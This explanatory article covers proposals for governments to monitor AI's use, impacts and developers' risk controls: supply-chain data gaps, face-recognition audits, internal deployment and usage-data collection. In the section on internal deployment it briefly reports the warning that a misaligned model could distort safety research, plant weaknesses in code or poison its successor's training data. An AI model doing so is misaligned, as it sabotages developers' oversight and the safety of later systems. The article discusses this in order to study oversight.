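# Government monitoring of the AI industry: proposals to collect data on AI's impacts and on how well developers can mitigate risk

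## What governments need to know about AI and why they do not know it

Government monitoring of the AI industry is the regular collection, by a public body, of information about who uses artificial intelligence (AI), how it affects people and the economy, and how well its developers control its risks. Governments already do this in other fields. Statistical offices combine thousands of prices into one inflation figure, labour departments count jobs, and health authorities published dashboards of infections during the COVID-19 pandemic. For AI, governments have a few surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's questions to businesses about their AI use, and they consult experts when something worries them. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argues that convening experts is too ad hoc and too slow, and proposes that governments start measuring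 AI themselves.

Five years later, the complaint is still current. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks told a US Senate hearing in July 2026 that labour statistics too often leave out how AI is changing the tasks within an occupation, which jobs will grow or shrink, and how workers move between them. Much of the evidence that would help answer such questions exists, but most of it is in the records of private companies, and no single company has all of it.

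### Who holds what

An AI product is built around a model, the trained program that turns a request into text, pictures or actions. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes the supply chain around the model. A developer trains the model, a model host runs it on its servers, an application provider builds a product on it, and a user uses the product. One of the paper's examples is Duolingo Max, a version of the language-learning app that ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4. When a learner asked why an answer in a French exercise was wrong, the app sent the question to servers that OpenAI ran or rented, GPT-4 produced an explanation there, and the app displayed it. OpenAI was both developer and host, and Duolingo was the application provider.

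| Actor | Information it typically holds | Information it typically lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (OpenAI) | Training data, results of internal tests, safety problems that came up in development | How people use the model when another company hosts it |
| Model host (OpenAI) | Number of requests, by customer, region and time; the text of the requests, within the limits of privacy terms | What happened after the user read the answer |
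| Application provider (Duolingo) | The purpose of a request, the user's account and feedback, the tools the model may use | How the same model behaves in other companies' products |
| User (the learner) | Whether the answer helped, and what came of it | Which model produced the answer and how well anyone tested it |

One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with its chatbot, ChatGPT. The roles can also be split between companies. The French company Mistral developed the model Mistral Large, and Microsoft hosts it on its Azure servers, so Microsoft receives usage data on a model it did not train. But users and application providers expect the host not to look at their requests, although hosts may still process anonymized usage data for safety monitoring or commercial reasons.

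This scattering of information matters because some risks are visible only when data from different organizations is combined. For example, an employer that screens CVs with AI can, with effort, check its own tool for bias, but it cannot tell whether a dozen other employers use tools built on the same model. If they do, an applicant whom the model scores unfairly low may be rejected by all of them. The company hosting the model could notice the concentration from its customer list and traffic, but it does not know which applicants were hired.

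Usage data is even harder to collect for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If a user runs such a model on rented cloud servers, the cloud company is at least a host that processes the requests. Someone who runs it on their own machine is their own host, and Stein and colleagues concede that collecting usage data at scale from many such small hosts would be difficult.

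An outsider with direct access to a model would still lack information about its use. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven things that developers and deployers have but people requesting evidence in disputes over AI do not. One is logs of the system in use, which the study treats as the primary source on how a system behaves in practice.

### Impacts, and the capacity to reduce risk

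A government might want to monitor two different things: AI's impacts on people and the economy, and developers' capacity to mitigate risk. One question about impacts is whether applicants with certain names get fewer interviews from employers that screen CVs with AI. Capacity to mitigate risk means the people, methods, controls and authority with which a developer can find, reduce and respond to the risks of its models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) supplies a good question about this capacity: what proportion of the changes to a developer's training pipeline, the system that produces its next model, does a human expert review?

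Answering one question does little to answer the other. A developer with careless controls may have caused no harm yet, and one with excellent controls may sell a model that works as intended and puts translators out of work. The evidence for each question also comes from different sources and at different times. Measuring interview rates requires records from employers, application providers and applicants, and can be done only after people have applied for jobs. The review figure comes from one company's records, and a government could in principle get it before anything goes wrong.

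Developers manage risk in fairly standard ways. Before release, staff test the model with set tasks that probe for dangerous skills, such as helping with cyberattacks, and with red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the model as an adversary would. Many developers also have a safety framework, a written policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a test shows danger. Under a typical clause, the developer tightens security and restricts how people may use the model if it can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Safeguards include filters on the model's output and checks on customers' identities. Once the model is in use, staff watch for misuse and close the accounts of people who commit crimes with it. Developers also need a way to respond to failures that get past these measures and to record what happened.

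*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It found only limited evidence on how well the practices work, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring. The report adds that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision, before release, that the remaining risk is acceptable. A government that asked only whether a developer has a framework would therefore learn little about how well that developer can mitigate risk.

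### Measuring once and measuring again

Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. Even a rough figure counts if it leaves the government less uncertain than before. Monitoring means continuing the same measurement over time to detect changes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a British study of how government might do this, also requires in its definition that the measurements be in a common format.

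Face recognition illustrates the difference between measuring AI systems once and monitoring them. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial computer vision systems and found that they performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types. IBM, whose system was among those tested, updated it. The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and also found significant demographic disparities. Both measurements were useful, but to learn whether the disparities were shrinking, a government would have to run the same tests on successive versions of the systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do this continuously.

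Without a common format, governments cannot reliably compare data from different sources. At the Senate hearing Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for standard definitions so that studies of AI and work "compare apples to apples". Developers' frameworks also use the same terms differently. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, a "High" risk level meant at OpenAI that a model needed security controls and safeguards, and at Meta that the company would not release the model. A count of "High" ratings across the industry would therefore have no clear meaning.

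### Why outsiders know less about models in internal use

Developers know things about their AI models that matter to governments' decisions and that governments have no good way of finding out, a problem known as information asymmetry. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how it performed in internal tests, but they publish only some of this. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used in training and how the dataset was built. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that such reasons can be good, but worries that the company then decides how much a government gets to know.

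While a product is on sale, outsiders can supply some of the information that governments lack. Users complain, researchers run their own tests, journalists investigate and competitors examine the product closely. None of this happens with internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that information about such models reaches the outside only when the company chooses to disclose it. For example, Anthropic reported that a model called Mythos Preview gave its staff an average fourfold increase in productivity. But Anthropic chose which figure to disclose, and a company with a less favourable one could have withheld it.

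The asymmetry matters more because the models developers keep to themselves seem to be more capable and less safe than the ones they release. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the public ones, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, raises the possibility that developers will never release their most advanced models. Kwon and Casper add that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to change experimental code or start training runs, which customers' chatbots do not have.

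A company's internal use of AI also affects what it later sells. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) or a compromised one could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successor's training data. Outsiders could examine the successor only after the damage was done. Charnock and colleagues therefore count a model as internally deployed whenever it does sensitive work inside the company, even if the public can use it too. Kwon and Casper apply the term only to models that are unavailable outside the developer's organisation. The wider definition seems more useful for monitoring, because a model continues to work on its successor after its own release.

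Regulators of other dangerous technologies begin oversight before a product reaches the market. US nuclear inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they begin testing. Kwon and Casper see a circular problem with AI, because a regulator needs information to oversee internal systems and needs oversight powers to get that information. In one attempt to solve this problem, the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework in October 2026 that would make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

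### A change of name in Washington

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the US Code's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A federal paper on Super Intelligence may therefore concern an ordinary CV-screening tool, although in the technology industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order does not apply to statutory documents, several agencies still mix the two terms, and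 Governor Gavin Newsom has told California's agencies to keep "artificial intelligence".

The new term is also in the title of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on the same day. Basu (2026) summed up the agreement in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as telling the companies to police themselves.

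### Five positions

Proposals for closing the information gap take five main positions, and a government could combine several of them.

- A public body should measure AI itself, from open information and from tests of systems that any customer can buy.
- Governments should collect usage and impact data from the companies along the supply chain, by legal compulsion where requests fail.
- Developers should report on how they manage risk, including the risks of models they use internally.
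- Governments should start with reports of incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits set for it, and widen the collection later.
- Companies should decide for themselves what to disclose, and governments should not compel them to hand over data.

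## The case for a public body that measures AI from open information

A government that measures AI from open information needs almost nothing from companies. Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark, then at the AI developer Anthropic, argued for this approach in August 2021. They wrote that AI kept catching governments off guard. As examples, they cited the rapid spread of face recognition by private companies such as Clearview AI, new techniques that made it easier to fake video, and recommendation systems that were radicalizing people on sites such as YouTube.

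They thought governments could have anticipated much of this, because the technologies had been in development for well over a decade. AI researchers post many of their papers online and measure progress on benchmarks, which are shared tests with published scores. Some progress is roughly predictable, because research on "scaling laws" had found that language models improve in a regular way as developers train them with more computing power. A government that followed this material could have started investigating bias in face recognition before the products were widely used.

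### What a government would measure

The proposal covers two categories, one of which is the capabilities and impacts of systems already in use. Government staff would test commercial products for bias and for robustness, meaning whether a system still works in conditions it was not built for. Where no good test existed, the government would pay for one. For example, it might fund a set of recordings in different regional accents to find out which ones speech recognition handles badly.

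The other category is new capabilities, which a government can follow by counting papers in each subfield, tracking benchmark scores and monitoring research inputs such as computing power and data. It can also combine measures, such as scores on ImageNet, a large set of photographs used to test image recognition, and ImageNet-A, a set of natural images that are unusually hard for programs to recognize. If scores rise on ImageNet but lag on ImageNet-A, capability is improving faster than reliability. A government could also concentrate on a field it cares about. Whittlestone and Clark suggest that Britain could measure progress in medical diagnosis, because it has National Health Service data, and that a government concerned with national security could measure progress in tracking pedestrians from one camera to the next.

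They list six uses for the results:

- checking that a product still complies with regulation after its maker has updated it
- ranking products publicly, as the Energy Star label does for energy efficiency, so that makers compete to do well
- giving impact assessments a common standard that industry has not written for itself
- comparing a country's AI research with that of other countries
- directing research money, for instance to a field with many papers and little progress
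- getting early warning of risks and opportunities, partly by watching who uses large amounts of computing power

Several of these give a government influence as well as knowledge, as Whittlestone and Clark acknowledge. For example, a company that expects to do poorly in a public ranking has a reason to fix its product before the ranking is published.

### A customer's view

A footnote limits the access governments would have under the proposal. They would regularly analyse what is on the market, but "would not seek to get privileged access to corporate information" beyond what a standard customer could expect. Whittlestone and Clark add that they are not asking for access to companies' internal intellectual property. They make one exception for security, where agencies may use classified data or exchange confidential information with industry about emerging threats.

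Measuring AI from open information would take little political effort, because it needs no new reporting law and doesn't require asking companies for data they could refuse to give. But a customer sees only their own dealings with a product, and some of the eight pilot projects that Whittlestone and Clark suggest need more information than that.

| Policy question | Pilot project | How far open information goes |
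|---|---|---|
| Are models biased? | Survey AI datasets for whom they leave out, and fund new ones | Far for public datasets, nowhere for a company's private ones |
| How competitive is the country? | Analyse research papers and technical results | Far, for published research |
| How fast is a field such as industrial robotics advancing? | Hold competitions | Far, if the leading teams enter |
| How can commercial progress be speeded up? | Fund better methods of assessment | Far |
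| How will AI change jobs? | Track the use of AI for particular tasks | Some way, with surveys of employers |
| What harm is AI doing? | Keep a national record of cases | Only to cases that someone makes public |
| Which sectors use AI? | Count the systems in use in each sector | Some way, with surveys |
| Whom should government regulate? | Track who controls talent, data and computing power | Some way, with estimates |

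The pilots on research need little from companies. The pilots on jobs, harm and adoption, which most directly concern AI's effects on people, depend on employers or victims for information that a customer cannot see.

### Face recognition as the test case

Whittlestone and Clark's main example is the pair of face-analysis studies from 2018 and 2019. The studies support their argument but also show a difficulty that Whittlestone and Clark don't discuss in their 2021 paper.

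*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products that classify a face as male or female. Existing test sets were poorly suited to this because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru so collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The error rates, in per cent, were as follows.

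| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's product was right about 94% of the time overall, but it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women, which a buyer who saw only the overall figure would not have known. Photograph quality might have explained the gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which were of good and consistent quality, and found the same pattern, with Microsoft's product misclassifying only darker-skinned women among those portraits.

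The companies' documentation gave no accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks and did not mention the training data. The researchers needed neither, since they only had to submit photographs and count wrong answers. This is good evidence for the 2021 proposal, because they exposed the problem using a customer's access.

Publishing the results also seems to have prompted the companies to improve. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. They also tested two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and Kairos, whose error rates for the same group were 31.4% and 22.5%. The contrast suggests that companies improve what somebody measures and publishes, but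 it does not prove this, because nobody had run the same test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017 and either might have been improving too. A standing programme would have collected the earlier figures needed to check.

The 2019 study, by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was far larger. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The photographs came from US police, visa, immigration and border records. A false positive occurs when a system matches photographs of two different people, and a false negative when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. False-positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false-negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On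 immigration photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans, though several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces. For some very accurate systems that search a whole database, NIST could detect no difference in false positives between groups, which is useful for a government buyer to know.

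The two studies cannot show whether face analysis was becoming fairer, because they tested different tasks and different systems. Buolamwini and Gebru tested how well software guessed gender, while NIST tested how well it matched identities, which uses different technology. Grother and colleagues complain that people had wrongly cited the gender results as evidence about face recognition. Developers chose which systems to send to NIST, and some were prototypes that customers could not necessarily buy.

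NIST has since built much of what was missing. For each algorithm that matches pairs of photographs, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists the false-positive rates for the best-served and worst-served groups by region of birth, age and sex, at a setting that produces 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. Those tables date from March 2025. NIST paused its face tests that August for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. By March 2026, NIST was publishing accuracy rankings again and developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms, according to the same outlet's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. So continuous public measurement of AI is feasible, at least for a narrow task with clear right answers. But developers still decide what to submit, whereas Whittlestone and Clark wanted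 governments to test the products on sale.

### Why inside government

Whittlestone and Clark would let outsiders, such as universities or companies, do part of the technical work, but want government to set the objectives and keep the core datasets, search tools and indexes. They expect the results to fit policy better when policymakers work closely with the people doing the measuring. Government would also gain staff who understand the technology and can advise other departments, and it could reuse the same tools for new questions without depending on a supplier.

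Having its own staff matters more now because tests stop being useful as AI improves. In a later book chapter, *Information Markets and AI Development*, Clark (2023) observed that benchmarks were becoming irrelevant at an increasing rate, and recommended that governments build infrastructure to monitor AI publications. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, scores on the programming test SWE-bench Verified rose in a single year from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline. The test can hardly register further progress beyond that point. This makes monitoring harder because somebody has to design each replacement and work out how its scores relate to the old ones.

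Clark's recent work gives private bodies a larger role. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) still say that legislatures lack technical capacity and that relying too heavily on industry for technical standards is undemocratic. They propose a market in which private regulators do the technical work under government licence.

Whittlestone and Clark think their proposal is most likely to fail if a government sets up a "measurement body" that has weak links to the relevant departments and produces figures that nobody needs to make a decision. They therefore advise starting with small pilots, each answering a question that a particular part of government has asked. They leave open whether the work should go to an existing agency, a new department or a network with a central team.

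### Three predictions, five years on

The paper ends with three predictions of what would happen if governments did not act. Governments have since done some of the work, as NIST has for face recognition, so the condition of inaction is only partly met.

The first prediction was that companies would take advantage of the lack of monitoring to deploy AI with negative externalities (harms to people outside the sale), and that governments would have no tools to respond. Stanford HAI counted 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. This increase is only weak support for the prediction, because the count also rises when more people use AI and when journalists pay more attention, and it cannot show that companies were exploiting a lack of monitoring. Testing the prediction properly would require the measurements that Whittlestone and Clark said were missing.

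Their second prediction, that the information gap between governments and companies would widen, has largely come true. In 2025 developers released 80 of 95 notable models without their training code, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or of the datasets used to train them. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

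Whittlestone and Clark also expected the gap to produce nasty surprises and then hurried, uninformed laws, but the evidence for this is thinner. In 2025 the first bans in the EU's AI Act took effect, Japan, South Korea and Italy passed AI laws, and the United States moved towards deregulation. Biometric Update reports that the EU has since reached a provisional agreement to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. The delay does not suggest haste, though it may mean that the first timetable was unrealistic.

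The 2021 proposal also probably would not have kept the gap from widening. Developers stopped publishing these details for their own reasons, and a government with only a customer's access could not have made them continue.

The third prediction was that other interests would fill the gap, most likely through company-funded monitoring schemes that served narrow commercial ends.

### Who measures AI now

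Organizations outside government already monitor AI. The best-known monitors in 2026 are probably the AI Index, Stanford HAI's annual report, and three non-profit efforts. Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models and estimates the computing power used to train them. METR tests how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI failures. The Ada Lovelace Institute examined several such efforts in 2023, though not METR, and found weaknesses in each.

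| Monitor | Who runs it | Method | Main weakness in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Stanford University | Yearly compilation of existing and original data | Parts go out of date before the next edition |
| Epoch AI's model database | Non-profit | Published details, with estimates where developers give none | Misses unreleased and undocumented models |
| AI Incident Database | Non-profit | Users submit news reports and editors select them | Favours spectacular failures over minor, widespread ones |
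| State of AI Report | Two investors | Yearly selection of what they find significant | May reflect the concerns of industry |
| Metaculus | Public benefit corporation | Combines many people's forecasts | Past forecasts expected AI advances too early |
| AI Watch | European Commission | Indexes, dashboards and case studies | Covers mainly Europe, without live data |

The Institute also had general worries about existing monitors. Some had shut down, others depended on individuals or small organizations that might stop at any time, and the crowdsourced ones needed unpaid volunteers. It also criticized benchmark scores, because a developer can inflate them, even by accident, by including the test questions in the training data, and because a high score on a set of tasks is weak evidence of effects on society. The Institute concluded that government needed its own monitoring, and went beyond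 the 2021 proposal by suggesting that companies could be required to disclose some information.

These monitors are also not fully independent of each other. Stanford HAI's figures on notable models come from Epoch AI, whose staff choose the models by hand, so finding the same trend in both sets of figures doesn't independently confirm it.

Industry helps fund and oversee the AI Index. The 2026 edition had funding from Google, OpenAI, the data company Quid, the technology firm Infosys, the US National Science Foundation and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, a secondary source. The steering committee includes James Manyika of Google and Clark, who helped make the prediction about funding and is still at Anthropic. Stanford HAI calls the Index independent, and warns readers that organizations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the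 field's data.

The other three have different backers. Epoch AI has relied largely on philanthropy, although OpenAI paid for the creation of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. METR has lived on donations and has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded, launched the AI Incident Database in 2020, and a separate non-profit now runs it. None of this looks like the narrowly commercial monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark feared.### Models that no customer can test

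The main objection to the 2021 proposal is that open information no longer covers the strongest models. Customers cannot test a system that its developer keeps inside the company, and no ranking of products on sale would include it. Early warning is affected most, because it might come only when the system goes on sale, if it ever does.

The best reply is that people mostly encounter AI in products they can buy or use, which a government can test without special access. Outsiders can also estimate some of what developers withhold. Epoch AI calculates the computing power used to train a model from the hardware or from the model's design and training data, and where it knows neither, it infers a figure from benchmark scores. These estimates let Stanford HAI show that computing power kept rising after leading developers stopped reporting the size of their models. They work poorly for a model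 that nobody outside the developer has heard of, but a government that already runs its own tests would at least have staff who could judge what the developer told it about such a model.

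## The case for collecting usage and impact data from companies

A government can buy a CV-screening tool and test it for bias, but as a customer it cannot find out how many employers use the tool, how many applications they process with it or which applicants they reject. Model hosts, application providers and employers have this data. Some researchers think governments should ask for it and, if that fails, pass laws to obtain it. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued for this in 2023, and a year later Stein and colleagues listed what governments might request.

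### Five kinds of information

The Institute sorts what a government could measure into five kinds of information:

- **Inputs**, such as the data, hardware, computing power and energy that go into a system. These help a government compare its own readiness for AI with that of other countries.
- **Facts about the model and its data**, such as who developed it and where, how many parameters it has and what it cost.
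- **Facts about the process**, such as which tests the developer ran, whether it assessed the likely impact and whether an ethics committee had a say. After a failure, a regulator could use these to judge whether poor testing was to blame.
- **Direct outputs and outcomes**, such as the number of users, the amount of text generated, the revenue, and documented accidents and misuse.
- **Externalities**, such as the environmental footprint, breaches of privacy and the loss of skills among people who rely on AI.

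Public information covers some of AI's inputs, models and processes, as long as developers choose to publish it. It covers much less about outcomes and externalities, the categories closest to AI's effects on people. A company at least knows its own user numbers and revenue, but possibly nobody has measured how much skill its users are losing.

The Institute's doubts about benchmark scores also apply to measuring AI's effects on society. In 2023 there were no consistent tests for bias or other social effects, and companies had no standard way to report whom a system might harm, how likely the harm was and what they had done about it. A translation model's score, for example, does not show a labour ministry how many translators have lost work. The European Commission's AI Watch project had also found in its own monitoring that benchmarks and competitions drove much of the progress in AI but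 were a poor guide for policymakers. The Institute worries that a government relying on scores would put too much money into tools that test well but serve society badly.

Companies may be more willing to share commercially sensitive information with a government than with a private monitor, and a government can legislate if they refuse. The Institute suggests that the British government could require developers to report details such as training data and computing power in a standard form. Cloud companies could demand the same documentation from customers who rent servers to train models.

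The Institute doesn't want central government to collect all the data itself. In health care, for instance, Britain's regulators of medical devices and care providers already deal with the makers of diagnostic tools and know how the tools fit into the health system. The Institute also concedes that Britain's powers often don't extend beyond its borders, while many of the most advanced capabilities come from abroad.

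### From use to harm

Stein and colleagues focus on what happens after a product goes on sale, and they divide the data into three kinds. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) ask a simple question about each kind.

Model integration and usage data shows which application providers build on a model, in which sectors and regions, and how heavily. The companies that host models usually have this data. A government could use it to notice that several water companies depend on the same model. Stein and Dunlop write that most governments do not currently know whether their courts or utility companies use AI.

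Application usage data comes from the product itself and shows how people use it. It includes logs, user feedback, flagged misuse and field tests. A CV-screening tool and a therapy app may send text to the same model, and the application provider is the one that knows which application the text came from.

To learn what harm AI causes, a government needs impact and incident data, which covers accidents, near misses and wider changes in society, such as shifts in employment. Companies often don't have this data, and AI can affect people who don't use it, such as a job applicant rejected after an AI tool scored their CV. So a government would also need to survey affected people and use its own economic statistics.

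The word "interconnected" in the title of the 2024 paper refers to two links, one of which is between the different kinds of data. If complaints about unfair job rejections rise, for example, an official cannot tell from the complaints alone whether AI is involved. Usage data would let the official check whether complaints are more common where employers use AI screening, and whether they cluster around one model. Either pattern would be a lead to investigate, but would not yet prove that AI was the cause.

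The data can also help governments identify who should fix a problem. If complaints cluster around one model, its developer may need to fix it. If they cluster around one product, while several others built on the same model are fair, the application provider more likely set that product up badly.

Stein and colleagues draw on other industries for evidence that collecting such data can work, and the evidence is mixed. Collecting data seems to help mainly where somebody has the means to act on it. The US Food and Drug Administration combines population-level data on a drug with doctors' individual observations, and can then add a warning label or take the drug off the market. In health care, incident reporting works best when standard corrective actions follow. Investigations of transport accidents have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

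### What a government would ask for

Stein and colleagues suggest nine data points to begin with, and are open about the drawbacks of each.

| Kind | Data point | Use | Drawback | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and model usage | Number of users and total requests | Measure how fast AI is spreading | Coarse, and a survey may be enough | The 45-million-user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act |
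| Integration and model usage | Requests by sector | Spot over-reliance and market concentration in critical sectors | May show competitors where the gaps in the market are | US Census Bureau survey of businesses' AI use |
| Integration and model usage | Requests by region | Compare AI use with economic outcomes | The same | Regional figures used in digital inclusion policy |
| Integration and model usage | Minutes per month when a host is down | Limit the harm from outages | Competition already rewards reliability | UK financial regulator's monitoring of payment services |
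| Application usage | Purpose of requests, such as CV screening | Decide which uses regulators should look at first | May reveal gaps in the market | US monitoring of how patients use drugs |
| Application usage | Tools an application may use, such as a web browser | Judge how far AI can act on its own | May be proprietary | None, as this is specific to AI |
| Application usage | Anonymized chat logs, with consent | Study flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy, and a biased sample | Anonymized payment data that the UK statistics office receives |
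| Incidents and impacts | Refused requests and closed accounts | Measure misuse and how well safeguards work | Rewards companies for detecting less, and may inform attackers | Digital Services Act reports on content moderation |
| Incidents and impacts | Incident reports | Prevent repeated failures and respond to crises | Costs, and no clear definition of an incident | Reporting in several other industries |

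Some of these precedents are better than others. Monitoring a host's downtime is much like monitoring a card network's. But the payment data is weak support for collecting chats, even with consent, because a payment record contains little more than an amount, a date and a shop, while a chat log may contain a diagnosis or a plan to leave a spouse. The Census Bureau's survey partly counts against collecting sector figures from hosts, because the bureau gets similar information by asking businesses directly.

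The misuse figures would be hard to interpret. If a company closes half as many accounts for misuse as it did the year before, misuse may have fallen, or the company may be putting less effort into detecting it.

Stein and colleagues recommend that a government request one of the nine data points first, then analyse it and judge whether it was useful before deciding what to ask for next. The government would need staff to do this, or money to pay outsiders.

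### An invented example

A made-up case shows what linking the data can add. Suppose a host reports that it processes 2,000,000 CV-screening requests a month and that 80% of them go through one model. An auditor separately finds that this model shortlists applicants from one group 3 percentage points less often than equally qualified applicants from other groups. The group makes up 30% of applicants.

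- Requests through the model: 2,000,000 × 0.80 = 1,600,000
- Requests concerning the group: 1,600,000 × 0.30 = 480,000
- Missing shortlistings: 480,000 × 0.03 = 14,400 a month

This estimate requires both the host's data on volume and the auditor's finding of a 3-point gap. The host doesn't know that the model is unfair, and the auditor doesn't know whether the gap affects a hundred applicants or half a million.

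The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- **Each applicant generates one request.** If the tool sends three requests per application, perhaps one each for education, experience and a summary, the estimate falls to 4,800.
- **Recruiters follow the model.** If they shortlist half of the wrongly rejected applicants anyway, it falls from 14,400 to 7,200.
- **The auditor measured the gap against a fair baseline.** If one of the 3 points reflects a real difference in qualifications, it falls to 9,600.

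If all three assumptions are wrong by that much, the corrected estimate is only 1,600, a ninth of the original. Errors in the assumptions multiply, so a figure based on linked data can look much more exact than it is. But linking more data would also help to correct it, because the application provider knows how many requests each application generates, and employers know how often their recruiters overrule the tool.

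Even the smallest of these figures would give a regulator reason to start with the model's developer, because one correction by the developer would reach every employer whose tool relies on the model. A regulator with only the audit might start by inspecting employers one at a time.

The 14,400 figure is a count of missing shortlistings, not people. Someone who applies for ten jobs could be counted several times. To find out how often that happens, a government would need to follow individual applicants, which is far more intrusive.

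### Asking, surveying or making companies monitor themselves

The least intrusive way for governments to get such data is to ask companies to share it voluntarily. Britain's Office for National Statistics continuously receives anonymized payment data from card companies and makes it available for economic research. A company that hosts AI models could similarly supply monthly usage totals by sector. When Stein and colleagues wrote, the British and American AI safety institutes also had voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models before release. Those agreements could be extended to cover data from after release.

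Voluntary arrangements are flexible because officials can change what they ask companies without changing the law. But these arrangements depend on companies' goodwill, and the companies that volunteer the most information may not be typical. Stein and Dunlop noted in 2024 that AI companies had declined to commit to sharing information voluntarily with public bodies.

The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the statistics office require businesses to submit specific data, and Stein and colleagues suggest this power as a framework for requests about AI. Compulsory surveys seem well suited to counts, such as requests by industry code, and companies with unflattering figures could not opt out. But officials need to know a good deal already to ask a precise question. "How much AI do your customers use?" would produce answers that nobody could add up, whereas "How many requests did you process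 in March for customers in each industry?" might work.

The EU's AI Act makes companies do the monitoring themselves. Under activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. For a CV-screening tool, this is usually the application provider, and some of the data may come from the employers who use the tool. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, the monitoring is meant to help providers improve their systems and correct problems in time, and it does not cover the sensitive operational data of police forces and other law enforcement users.

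Stein and colleagues cite Article 72 as an example of mandatory reporting, but it seems to fall short of that, because the provider gathers the data for its own evaluation and a government that wants to see it generally has to ask. According to CMS's *Governance and post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance* (2024), authorities have extensive powers to demand documents, but they may request only what is strictly necessary for checking compliance and must delete it when they no longer need it for that purpose. Although these limits protect companies and users, they make the powers a poor basis for a statistical series that runs for years. Stein and colleagues also warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality when the incentives are wrong, and cite research on drug companies' studies of medicines already on sale.

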